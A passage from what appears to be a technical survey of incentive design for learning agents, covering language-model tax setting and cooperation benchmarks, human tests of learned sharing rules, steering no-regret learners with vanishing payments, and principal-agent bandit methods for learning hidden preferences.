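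*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months, mostly with the model Qwen-Turbo. Each month, every household decided how willing it was to work and how much of its money to spend. A language model received the households' incomes and wealth and had "total freedom" to set the tax rates it judged best for society. In one published example, it raised every US rate except the lowest, taking the top rate from 37% to 45%.

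The language model's taxes scored no higher than US rates or the Saez formula on equality times average wealth for the first 40 months, but scored higher than both over the last 40. Results were similar when two other language models set the taxes, although GPT-4o's lead disappeared near the end.

The most striking result was that the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity. More than 10% of its households were out of work, compared with 2% to 5% under the other systems. In Gather-Trade-Build, the untaxed economy always had the highest output. Wang and colleagues measured productivity by wealth, which explains some of the difference, but not the unemployment. Workers trained by reinforcement learning work more when they keep more of what they earn, because that raises their reward, but nothing makes a language model respond the same way when it is prompted to say how willing it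 is to work.

### Fixed rules for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested established rather than learned ways of supporting cooperation. It used four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting someone with an investment, and a game in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. The players were language models released in 2024 or 2025, namely Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points.

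One of the mechanisms was a contract under which players pay each other based on their actions. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. If every defector has to pay the other player 1.5, a player facing a cooperator earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, and a player facing a defector earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then the better choice either way, and no outside designer has to supply any money. The models proposed contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to accept the winning one.

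Another mechanism was a mediator, a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it and can cooperate only with others who have also delegated. The models also proposed and voted on mediators. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column shows results from a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn most.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
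|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent moves shown | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves shown as well | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. But everyone always defecting is also an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, so the theory does not predict the large differences in the table.

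The models also benefited unequally. Under contracts, the two versions of Gemini earned more than they would have under full cooperation, which is possible only if other models earned less than they would have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got just 56% of the possible gain. Each pairing ran only three times per game and mechanism, so the overall averages are more reliable than the scores of individual models.

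For a designer, the important difference between language models and the learners in earlier sections is speed. A language model that understands a contract can cooperate in the first round, so a payment mainly needs to be large enough to make cooperation the better choice. But a model may not understand the contract, and even when GPT-4o recognised that an action was best, it sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

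### Taxes and sharing rules tested on people

The strongest evidence comes from experiments with people. In *The AI Economist*, an earlier version of the tax study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tested a learned tax schedule on paid online participants without retraining it. In that version's simulations, the learned taxes had beaten Saez taxes by 16% on the balance between equality and output. With people, the two were about equal on that measure, though the learned taxes did better on the measure that favours the poor. The 2022 article omits this experiment.

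Balaguer and colleagues' sharing rule, trained on simulated learners, raised earnings in human groups. Democratic AI, which Raphael Koster and others introduced in 2022 in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, learned a rule for a similar game from human behaviour, with the aim of winning votes. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include some of its developers, describe the game and the results. Four players again pay into a common pool, which grows before the designer divides it. One player gets 10 coins per round, and the other three get the same smaller amount, between 2 and 10. The designer learned its rule as follows:

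1. People play under several hand-written sharing rules and vote for the ones they prefer.
2. Neural networks learn to imitate how these people play and vote.
3. The designer trains against the imitations to win as many votes as possible.
4. New people play under the learned rule and a rival rule, then vote between them.

The learned rule paid players mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. It won more votes than either the researchers' own rules or people who took the role of designer. When all players started with 10 coins, it rewarded contributions more steeply than a proportional rule would. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that this helped people learn sooner that contributing pays.

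A rule can be popular without giving every player a reason to contribute. Suppose the pool grows by 60%, one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and the designer divides the pool in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 6.4 coins. If the rich player gives only half while the others still give everything, it ends with about 7.5, and if it gives nothing, it keeps 10. A selfish rich player would therefore contribute nothing, even though it would then get no share of the pool. The three poorer players gain from the rule as long as the rich player contributes, and they can outvote that player.

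Another difficulty is that the imitations are trained on how people played under old rules, and people may behave differently under a new one. A follow-up, HCMD-zero, handles this by repeating the process. It starts with a random rule, collects play and votes, trains imitations and a better rule, and then tests that rule on new people to collect the next set of data. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by researchers.

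### From these tests to real institutions

A simulated economy can show whether a learning method finds good taxes for a given kind of worker, but not that real workers are of that kind. Zheng and colleagues adjusted Gather-Trade-Build until its incomes under US taxes roughly matched US incomes in 2018, but economies whose workers respond very differently to taxes could produce the same incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version of the AI Economist that modelled lockdowns and unemployment during the Covid-19 pandemic and reproduced some of what governments did. Matching past events is better evidence than matching incomes, but still weak evidence about policies that nobody has tried.

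The simulated workers also lack some of the responses that governments worry about most. In Gather-Trade-Build, they can shift income between years, but they cannot hide it or move abroad. A real worker who faces a 60% tax rate can save 6 coins by hiding 10, but a designer trained where hiding income is impossible does not learn to account for this. Workers' skills never change, so high taxes cannot discourage education. The simulation covers only ten tax years, so a policy whose main harm appears after a generation would look harmless.

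The simulated workers in the AI Economist also had about a million episodes to learn how to respond to taxes, whereas real taxpayers have only a few decades, and the rates often change before they have worked out what to do. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

Experiments with people measure how people respond instead of assuming it, but only in short games for small sums. The participants also had little reason to try to influence later rules, which would apply only to other groups. In a real institution, the same people would live under the next rule. A rich player in the sharing game who knew this could contribute nothing for a while under every rule that favoured the poor. The networks would learn to imitate that refusal, and the designer would learn to offer the rich player more.

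## How cheaply can no-regret learners be steered?

Simulations and experiments show how an incentive affects the agents tested, but a theorem can also cover untested agents if it relies on only weak assumptions about them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, and show that a designer can lead these agents to an equilibrium of its choice with payments that shrink to zero on average. They call this the *steering problem*, and their solution builds on an older result about promises that the designer rarely has to keep.

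### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first presented in 2003) studies a designer that can influence a game only by promising payments that depend on what the agents do. The agents trust it to pay, but it cannot change the rules, forbid any action or impose fines.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one if it is the only user, and half as much if both agents choose the same provider. The designer wants agent 1 on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Each agent is then better off choosing the provider the designer wants for it, whatever the other agent does. If both do so, the designer pays nothing.

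The price of an outcome $z$ is the least that the designer must pay when the agents comply:

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\big]$$

For each agent, the formula uses the most that agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from $z$. The designer must pay the agent that amount when $z$ is played. It can promise payments as large as necessary for other outcomes, because it never has to make them if the agents comply. The required payment at $z$ is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies this approach to transport services because it doesn't require searching for equilibria.

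Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has a price of 2, since each of the two players would gain 1 by defecting. Payments can shrink to zero only if the target is already an equilibrium, because no-regret learners would abandon any other target if the payments fell below its price.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents never choose a *dominated* action, meaning one that never does better than some other action and sometimes does worse. Learners violate this assumption because they may have to try an action to find out that it is bad. In the example, the designer owes 10 every time both agents try the fast provider.

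Colluding agents could do this deliberately. If both chose the fast provider, they would together collect 16 a round, including the payment, compared with 10 for complying. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave collusion as an open problem. The no-regret assumption rules out this scheme unless agent 1 shares the proceeds, because agent 2 gets only 3 in each such round and could have had 4.

### Steering a stag hunt

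The steering problem requires both the average payment per round and the *directness gap* to tend to zero. The directness gap adds up the differences between how often each outcome occurred and how often it should have occurred. The designer knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret.

In one stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting stag gets 0 and the other gets 3. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, and the designer wants both to hunt stag. The price formula gives zero, which the designer can achieve by promising 1 to anyone who hunts stag alone. But if both players hunt hare, each gets 1 and would get only the promised 1 by switching, so they could hunt hare forever without regret.

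Zhang, Farina and colleagues break such ties with a small bonus $\alpha$. A player who hunts stag receives $\alpha$ if the other player also hunts stag, and $1+\alpha$ if the other hunts hare. The table gives one player's total reward.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | $4+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ |
| **Hare** | 3 | 1 |

Hunting stag is now better than hunting hare by at least $\alpha$, whatever the other player does. A player's regret against always hunting stag therefore grows by at least $\alpha$ in each round it hunts hare. A player whose regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R$ hunts hare at most $R/\alpha$ times.

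The designer pays a player at most $\alpha$ in every round, plus 1 in each round when the other player hunts hare. The average payment to each player is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{R}{\alpha T}$$

A larger bonus makes mistakes rarer but costs more in rounds without mistakes. Many standard algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt T$. With $R=\sqrt T$, the bound on payments is lowest at $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$, where it equals $2T^{-1/4}$. The share of rounds in which a player hunts hare is then at most $T^{-1/4}$.

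Over 10,000 rounds, the best bonus is 0.1. Each player then hunts hare in at most 1,000 rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.2. A bonus of 0.5 would limit hunting hare to 200 rounds but raise the bound on the average payment to 0.52. A bonus of 0.02 would give the same payment bound because it allows 5,000 rounds of hunting hare. Over 100 million rounds, the best bonus is 0.01, each player hunts hare in at most 1% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.02.

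The same method works for any one-shot game and any equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If base rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its equilibrium action receives a payment of $\alpha$ when all the others play theirs and $1+\alpha$ when any of them doesn't. The extra 1 covers any loss the agent might suffer from the others' deviations.

### Why a fixed total budget fails

The average payment per round shrinks over time, but the total grows. In the stag hunt, the bound on total payments to each player is 2,000 after 10,000 rounds and 2 million after 100 million rounds. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total, however large, is enough to steer every no-regret learner.

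The proof uses a simple coordination game, but the argument also works in the stag hunt. Suppose the designer has 500 to spend, and both players hunt hare by default. To give either player a reason to switch, the designer must offer that player more than 1 for hunting stag alone. Each time, the player hunts stag, collects the payment and goes back to hunting hare in the next round. The designer can make fewer than 500 such payments.

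In all other rounds, hunting hare is a best reply, so it causes no regret compared with hunting stag. The exceptional rounds add a limited total regret, which $\sqrt T$ eventually exceeds. The players therefore satisfy the no-regret assumption while hunting hare in all but a few hundred rounds, however long the game lasts.

These players behave very differently from ordinary learners. A policy-gradient learner that has come to prefer hunting stag has no reason to switch back, and a designer that knows how its agents learn can use this to stop paying. So the designer needs an unlimited total budget because it knows so little about the agents. The two results also leave a wide gap between a fixed total, which is too little, and one that grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, which is enough.

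### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, such as poker, a strategy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it might face, but one round of play reaches only some of those situations. How well steering works depends on whether the designer sees the agents' whole strategies or only the moves they make during play.

A designer might see whole strategies if the agents are programs. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention a system administrator who runs algorithms that users submit and can read them but not alter them. If $d$ is the target and $x$ is what the agents actually do, the designer can then pay agent $i$

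$$p_i(x) = \alpha f_i(x_i) + \big[u_i(x_i, d_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i})\big] + c_i(x_{-i})$$

The first term is a bonus that depends on how closely the agent follows the target. The term in brackets adjusts the agent's reward to what it would be if all the others had followed the target. The last term keeps the payment from being negative, and it doesn't affect the agent's choice because it depends only on what the others do. Together, these terms make following the target the best strategy for every agent. The average payment and the directness gap both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, as in one-shot games, and no single payment exceeds a fixed limit.

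A designer that sees only the path cannot use this rule, because it would need to know what the agents would have done elsewhere. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that for any fixed limit on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails. Their example is a stag hunt with many players. With ten players, one of 11 equally likely cases occurs in each round:

- In ten of the cases, a single player decides, a different one in each case. That player gets 1/2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag, and the others get nothing.
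- In the last case, the players decide in turn, starting with one chosen at random. If anyone chooses hare, the round ends and everyone gets 0. If all choose stag, each gets 1.

A player cannot tell which case it is in. Everyone hunting stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone hunting hare is an equilibrium too.

Suppose everyone hunts hare and the designer wants to persuade one player to switch to stag. Switching lowers that player's payoff by 1/2 in one case out of 11. If the designer pays the player for choosing stag when deciding alone, the payments have to continue after everyone has switched, so the average payment never vanishes. The designer can otherwise pay only when the player goes first in the group hunt, chooses stag, and sees the next player choose hare. This happens in one round out of 110, so the payment has to be at least 5 to make up for the loss. With 100 players it has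 to be at least 50. For any fixed limit on the payment, a game with enough players requires more.

The designer can still succeed if the largest payment may grow with the number of rounds $T$. It pays every agent $\alpha$ when all of them have followed the target along the path. Otherwise, it pays a large amount $P$ to each agent that has followed it. If regret is of order $\sqrt T$, $\alpha$ shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$ and $P$ grows as $T^{1/8}$.

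The proof is harder than for one-shot games because following the target is no longer a dominant strategy. Each agent's incentive to follow it depends partly on the others doing so, and the large payment must be big enough to get agents to start following. The average payment shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$. The directness gap still shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ in the detailed theorem, although the paper's introduction gives $T^{-1/8}$ for both.

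### Equilibria that require chance

In some games, the equilibrium the designer wants requires agents to randomise. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A third person, who makes no choice, loses 10 whenever the players match. In the best equilibrium for the group, both players choose at random with equal chances, so they match only half the time.

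Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments alone cannot steer players to this equilibrium unless the average payment stays above zero. Without payments, the players can always choose A, which is also an equilibrium and causes no regret. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the designer must pay each player at least 2, because each could gain that much by switching to match the other. The designer could also offer payments that make every equilibrium involve randomisation, but then it must pay one of the players more than 2 whenever they fail to match.

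The designer can solve this problem by tossing a coin for each player and privately advising each one which action to take. Obeying the advice is now a single, definite strategy, so the designer can pay for obedience as it paid for hunting stag. Monderer and Tennenholtz had shown that such a designer can make obedience the best choice without paying anything when everyone obeys. If all rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$, the designer promises $2M+1$ to an obedient player whenever someone else disobeys.

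The same approach works for correlated equilibria, in which the designer coordinates the advice it gives different agents. In games with several moves, the designer can also base its advice on facts that it knows and the agents don't, such as hidden cards. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that the designer can steer agents to such equilibria at the same rates as before. Adding advice enlarges the game, so to keep it manageable, their designer stops advising once two agents have disobeyed.

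### Finding the target while steering

A designer that knows the agents' rewards can compute the best equilibrium before it starts steering. In a large game, this takes much more computation than one step of a learning algorithm. Zhang, Farina and colleagues therefore also describe an *online* version, in which the designer improves its target while it steers.

The designer is then a no-regret learner too, and what it learns is an advice strategy $\mu$. After each round, it scores the possible advice strategies by

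$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,u_0(\mu) - \sum_i g_i(\mu, x_i)$$

Here $u_0(\mu)$ is the designer's benefit if everyone obeys, and $g_i(\mu,x_i)$ is how much more agent $i$ would gain from its current strategy $x_i$ than from obeying, if all the others obey. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the number of rounds, so the designer increasingly avoids advice that agents have reason to ignore.

The average payment, the directness gap and the designer's shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink as $T^{-1/6}$. This method requires the designer to see whole strategies in games with several moves, but only actions in one-shot games.

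Even if the designer doesn't know which deviations the agents can consider, the online version's result approaches the best achievable against those deviations. If the agents overlook some ways to gain by disobeying, the designer may do better than in any ordinary equilibrium.

### Steering in poker and other test games

In the experiments by Zhang, Farina and colleagues, the designer saw only the path of play and tried to steer the agents toward an equilibrium it had computed in advance. The agents used CFR+, a no-regret algorithm developed for poker, to learn four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a very small deck; a game of smuggling and bribery; a tiny version of Battleship; and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers.

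The values of $\alpha$ and $P$ in the theorem were too extreme to be practical. The researchers instead fixed $P$ at a small value and adjusted $\alpha$ based on the agents' current distance from the target. Steering began after ten rounds without payments. In most tests, a $P$ of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Larger values of $P$ worked faster but cost more.

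The impossibility result for fixed payment limits therefore seems to describe unusually difficult games. However, the agents in these four games all used the same algorithm, which is better behaved than the theorem requires. Another experiment used a different no-regret algorithm in a two-player stag hunt with several moves. Without payments, the agents reached the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points shown, and payments that shrank over time led them to the better one.

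### When the designer does not know the rewards

The steering methods above require the designer to know what the agents value. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* removed this requirement for one-shot games, and Yorulmaz and Başar later did so for games with several moves. Their designer sees only the path of play and has to learn the agents' preferences, compute a target and steer the agents toward it in a single run.

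Monderer and Tennenholtz had found a case in which a designer that lacks information cannot succeed, however much it pays. An agent knows which of two games it is playing, and the designer doesn't. The designer would have to pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second in one game, and at least 1 more for the second than for the first in the other, so no single set of promises works for both. Yorulmaz and Başar's designer avoids this problem because the agents' preferences never change, so it can learn them and adjust its payments.

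The method sets aside about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds for tests, which is 1% of 100 million rounds. It combines three activities:

1. **Learning.** In a test, the designer pays all the other agents to keep to a fixed pattern and offers one agent a payment for a particular action. If the agent chooses that action at least three quarters of the time, the offer is about enough or more. If it does so at most a quarter of the time, the offer is about right or too low. By testing two payments at each stage, the designer narrows down the agent's threshold.
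2. **Computing.** The designer runs two no-regret algorithms on its current estimates. One looks for advice that serves its goal, and the other looks for the most profitable way to disobey that advice.
3. **Steering.** In the remaining rounds, the designer gives the average of the advice found so far and uses the payment rule for designers that see only the path.

Measuring preferences to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Yorulmaz and Başar prove that no method can do better. The table compares their result, in the last row, with those of Zhang, Farina and colleagues. The table assumes regret of order $\sqrt T$ and omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large. The last column shows how long the average payment takes to fall to 0.1 when base rewards lie between 0 and 1.

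| Game and information | Average payment | Directness gap | Largest single payment | Rounds until average payment is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, known target | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | fixed | 10,000 |
| Several moves, known target, whole strategies visible | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | fixed | 10,000 |
| Several moves, known target, only the path visible | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | grows as $T^{1/8}$ | 100 million |
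| Several moves, target found online, whole strategies visible | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | fixed | 1 million |
| Several moves, unknown rewards, target found online, only the path visible | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | grows as $T^{1/8}$ | 100 million |

The shortfall from the best equilibrium also shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ in the last row, faster than in the row above even though the designer knows less. This is possible partly because Yorulmaz and Başar assume that agents have low regret separately for each label the designer shows them before a round. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), an earlier paper by Yorulmaz and others, made a similar assumption.

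Without separate guarantees, an agent's good results in one test could make up for poor results in another, and the designer would misread its preferences. A program can easily keep a separate record for each label, but a person would probably carry habits over from one test to the next. Yorulmaz and Başar list replacing this assumption with a more standard one as an open problem.

The method is also slow when important situations are rare. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the probability of reaching a situation, so it is 10,000 times higher for a situation that comes up once in 100 rounds than for one that comes up every round. The designer has to run tests for every combination of complete strategies, and even two-player Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, has 4,096 of them.

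The payments can also become very large. With two agents and 100 million rounds, the designer pays an obedient agent 160 whenever the other disobeys, although no base reward is above 1.

Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt and on two-player Kuhn poker, again with CFR+ agents. In the stag hunt, the agents began obeying the advice almost immediately, but the advice was close to random at first and took much longer to improve. In poker, the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall all fell over 50,000 steering rounds after an unsettled start. These measurements leave out the rounds the designer used for tests, so they understate what learning requires in total.

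### What low regret does not promise

A regret bound limits the total payoff an agent loses through mistakes, but not when it makes them. In the stag hunt with 10,000 rounds and a bonus of 0.1, both players could hunt stag for 9,000 rounds and then hare for the last 1,000. Each would have a regret of exactly 100, which the assumption allows. A designer who needs the right behaviour on a particular day, for example to keep a power grid running, therefore has no guarantee of getting it.

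Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, point out that no-regret guarantees usually concern averages, and that strategies can keep changing from round to round even when their averages settle. They model a particular family of learning rules instead, which lets them ask whether one player can steer the others to a chosen state through its own moves.

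Knowing that average regret tends to zero also does not guarantee anything over a finite number of rounds. For that, the designer needs a numerical upper bound on regret, and the result depends on that bound being correct. If the stag hunt players' regret can reach 1,000 instead of 100, a bonus of 0.1 no longer guarantees anything over 10,000 rounds, because they could hunt hare in all of them.

Even with a correct limit, the general theorem gives only a weak bound over short periods. With two agents, base rewards between 0 and 1, and regret of at most $\sqrt T$, the bound on the average payment after 1,000 rounds is about 1, the same as the highest base reward. It falls to 0.1 only after about 10 million rounds. The experiments suggest that common algorithms do much better, but a designer that relies on this is assuming more about the agents than low regret.

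The theorems also don't establish when the designer can stop paying. If both players return to hunting hare after the payments end, neither incurs regret by doing so, so the no-regret assumption alone cannot rule this out.

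## How can a designer learn payments when preferences are hidden?

A health service that pays patients to take their medicine can see whether they take it, but not how much they dislike doing so. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives this example and that of paying landowners to leave forests standing. In both cases the designer has to infer preferences from the choices it sees.

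Yorulmaz and Başar's designer needed about $T^{3/4}$ of its $T$ rounds for such inference because it assumed little about its agents beyond low regret. A designer facing a single agent that knows its own rewards needs only about $\log_2 T$ rounds per action.

### Finding the smallest sufficient payment

Suppose an agent gets 0.70 from action A and 0.33 from action B, while the designer gets 0.20 from A and 0.90 from B. The agent picks whichever action gives it more, including any payment, so it will choose B if the designer pays it more than 0.37 to do so. The designer knows only that this threshold lies between 0 and 1.

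The designer offers 0.5 for B, and the agent accepts, so the threshold is at most 0.5. The designer then offers 0.25, which the agent refuses, and 0.375, which the agent accepts. Each answer halves the remaining range, which is less than 0.001 wide after ten offers.

With more actions, the threshold for action $a$ is the gap between the agent's best action and $a$. If $s_a$ is the agent's reward from $a$, then

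$$\pi_a^* = \max_{a'} s_{a'} - s_a$$

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) searches for each action's threshold in this way and adds $1/T$ to the result to avoid ties. The final payment is at most $2/T$ too high, so the designer overpays by at most 2 over $T$ rounds.

The designer usually has to learn its own rewards too, because they vary randomly and it sees them only for the action the agent takes. Researchers call this problem the *repeated principal-agent bandit*. In Scheid and colleagues' method, the designer first learns how much it must pay to induce each action, then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on its own reward minus the payment.

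Its regret is the shortfall from what an informed designer would have earned. If $\theta_a$ is the designer's average reward from action $a$, an informed designer earns

$$\mu^* = \max_a\,(\theta_a - \pi_a^*)$$

per round. In the example that is $0.90-0.37=0.53$, so a designer that never pays and gets 0.20 has a regret of 0.33 per round. Because the designer has to make up exactly what the agent gives up, the best action for the designer is also the one with the highest combined reward, here 1.23 for B against 0.90 for A.

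With $K$ actions, the regret of Scheid and colleagues' method grows at most as $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. No method can do much better, since even a designer that knew every threshold would still have to learn its own rewards. Dogan and colleagues had earlier achieved regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ by offering random payments and fitting the agent's rewards to its choices. Scheid and colleagues point out, however, that this bound grows exponentially with the number of actions.

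### When the agent's estimates move

Halving assumes the threshold doesn't change. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) studies an agent that doesn't know its rewards and relies on the average reward it has received from each action so far.

Suppose this agent has tried A nine times for an average of 0.70, and the designer has narrowed the threshold for B to between 0.3125 and 0.375. The designer offers 0.344. The agent refuses, chooses A and happens to get a reward of 1. Its average for A rises to 0.73, which moves the threshold to 0.40, above the designer's range. The agent then refuses every remaining offer in the search and the final payment of about 0.375.

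Liu and Ratliff make three changes:

1. After each refusal, the designer immediately repeats the lowest offer that has worked. If the agent refuses that too, the threshold has left the range and the search stops.
2. The designer adds a margin to the final payment to cover later movements in the agent's averages. The margin shrinks as the agent gains experience.
3. The designer keeps paying for some rounds of actions it has already ruled out.

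The last change is useful because the threshold for B depends on the agent's estimate of A. If the agent has rarely tried A, one lucky reward can move that threshold a long way. In a problem with two actions, a designer that has ruled out A still pays for about 100 rounds of it after a phase of 10,000 rounds.

The designer also has to rule out actions without seeing the agent's averages, so it lets the agent make the comparison. It includes its own average reward from each action in the payment for that action, and adds 1 if the action has not been ruled out. In the example, it would offer 1.20 for A and 1.90 for B. The agent compares $0.70+1.20$ with $0.33+1.90$ and picks B, the action with the higher combined reward. In the actual test, the designer offers a little extra for one action and rules it out if the agent still prefers another.

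With these changes, regret grows at most as $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$, almost as slowly as with an agent that knows its rewards. However, regret here is measured against a designer that knows the agent's current averages, not its true rewards. If the agent undervalues B after an unlucky start, that designer also has to pay extra to get B chosen.

### When the agent also explores

An agent that sometimes picks actions at random can ruin the designer's search with one random choice. If it randomly picks A when offered 0.5 for B, the designer concludes that the agent needs more than 0.5 to pick B and overpays by at least 0.13 from then on. If it randomly picks B when offered 0.25, the designer settles on a payment that the agent will normally refuse.

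Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, avoid relying on any single choice. In some rounds their designer offers random payments for all the actions. If it offers 0.6 for B and 0.1 for A and the agent picks B, then A is probably worth at most 0.5 more to the agent than B. The designer estimates the agent's rewards by finding the values that fit all past choices best, where the error in each round is

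$$\max_{a}\,(s_a+\pi_a) - (s_{c}+\pi_{c})$$

with $c$ the action the agent chose and $\pi_a$ the payment offered for $a$. This is how much the agent would have lost by its choice if the estimated rewards were correct, so a few random choices cannot outweigh many sensible ones. The data reveal only differences between rewards, but payments depend only on those differences.

The method works with any learning algorithm that makes the agent's mistakes rare quickly enough. In round $t$, the probability that the agent fails to pick its best action, payments included, must be at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$. If the constant is 1, the agent can make mistakes in about 3% of choices around round 10,000. Dogan and colleagues prove that a simple ε-greedy agent meets this condition.

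However, their designer learns very slowly. It adds a safety buffer to each payment, and the buffer shrinks only as $t^{-1/12}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Between round 1,000 and round 1 million, it falls by less than half. Regret grows roughly as $T^{11/12}$.

Liu and Ratliff handle the agent's exploration by repeating the whole search until at least one run has probably been free of random choices. The designer can't tell which run that is, so it sorts the resulting payments and tries the lowest first, moving up whenever the agent refuses too often. It therefore never pays more than the undisturbed run would have suggested. The designer also repeats each test for ruling out an action and uses the median result. Regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the agent knows its true rewards whenever it isn't exploring. Liu and Ratliff interpret the agents that Dogan and colleagues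 study as having this knowledge.

### Paying a firm to pollute less

A payment can also come from someone the agent harms. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) considers two firms on a river, where each unit the upstream firm produces reduces the downstream firm's profit.

Suppose the upstream firm earns $4q-q^2/2$ from producing $q$ units, and each unit costs the downstream firm 1. Left alone, the upstream firm produces 4 units and earns 8. Their combined profit is highest at 3 units, where the upstream firm earns 7.5, or 0.5 less, and the downstream firm saves 1. Both are therefore better off if the downstream firm pays the upstream firm between 0.5 and 1 to produce 3 units. This illustrates the economist Ronald Coase's argument that bargaining can correct such harms, which textbooks usually present for firms that already know their profits.

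Scheid and colleagues prove a version of Coase's theorem for firms that are still learning. Without payments, an upstream firm with vanishing average regret settles on 4 units, and the two firms together continue to lose 0.5 per round. With payments, the downstream firm can learn an offer that brings the average loss per round toward zero. Scheid and colleagues also cite a study of Danish waterworks paying farmers to pollute less, in which bargaining fell short of Coase's prediction, partly because neither side had perfect information.

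The upstream firm may use any learning rule that has low regret over every period in which the payment stays constant. Liu and Ratliff object that this condition excludes an agent that always chooses the action with the highest average reward so far, since such an agent may abandon a good action after an unlucky start and never try it again.

The table compares the results, leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of actions. The third column shows how many times longer the interaction must last to halve the designer's average regret.

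| How the agent chooses | Regret grows as | Rounds to halve the average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its rewards | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times | Dogan and colleagues; Scheid and colleagues |
| Picks its truly best action, with mistakes that fade | $T^{11/12}$ | 4,096 times | Dogan and colleagues |
| The same | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times | Liu and Ratliff |
| Follows its averages | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times | Liu and Ratliff |
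| Follows its averages and explores | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times | Liu and Ratliff |
| Has regret of order $\sqrt t$ over any period of constant payments | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times | Scheid and colleagues |

For an agent that follows its averages and explores, the only known lower bound is of order $\sqrt T$, so a method with a better rate than $T^{2/3}$ may exist.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the approach of estimating payments first and then using them to Markov decision processes, where, unlike in a bandit, the agent's choice affects what it can do next. Average welfare still approaches the optimum if the agent has low regret and explores enough, but estimating the payments takes longer.

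### Learning from smooth responses

An agent that only accepts or refuses gives the designer one bit of information per offer. If its behaviour shifts gradually with the payment, the size of the shift is informative too.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this for an agent whose policy is a smooth function of how much each action is worth to it. Suppose there is one state and the agent's log-odds of choosing B over A equal B's total reward minus A's, divided by 0.2. If the designer sees the agent choose B 30% of the time, it can calculate that raising the payment for B by 0.1 will increase this to about 41%. The designer doesn't need to know the base rewards, because the 30% already reflects them.

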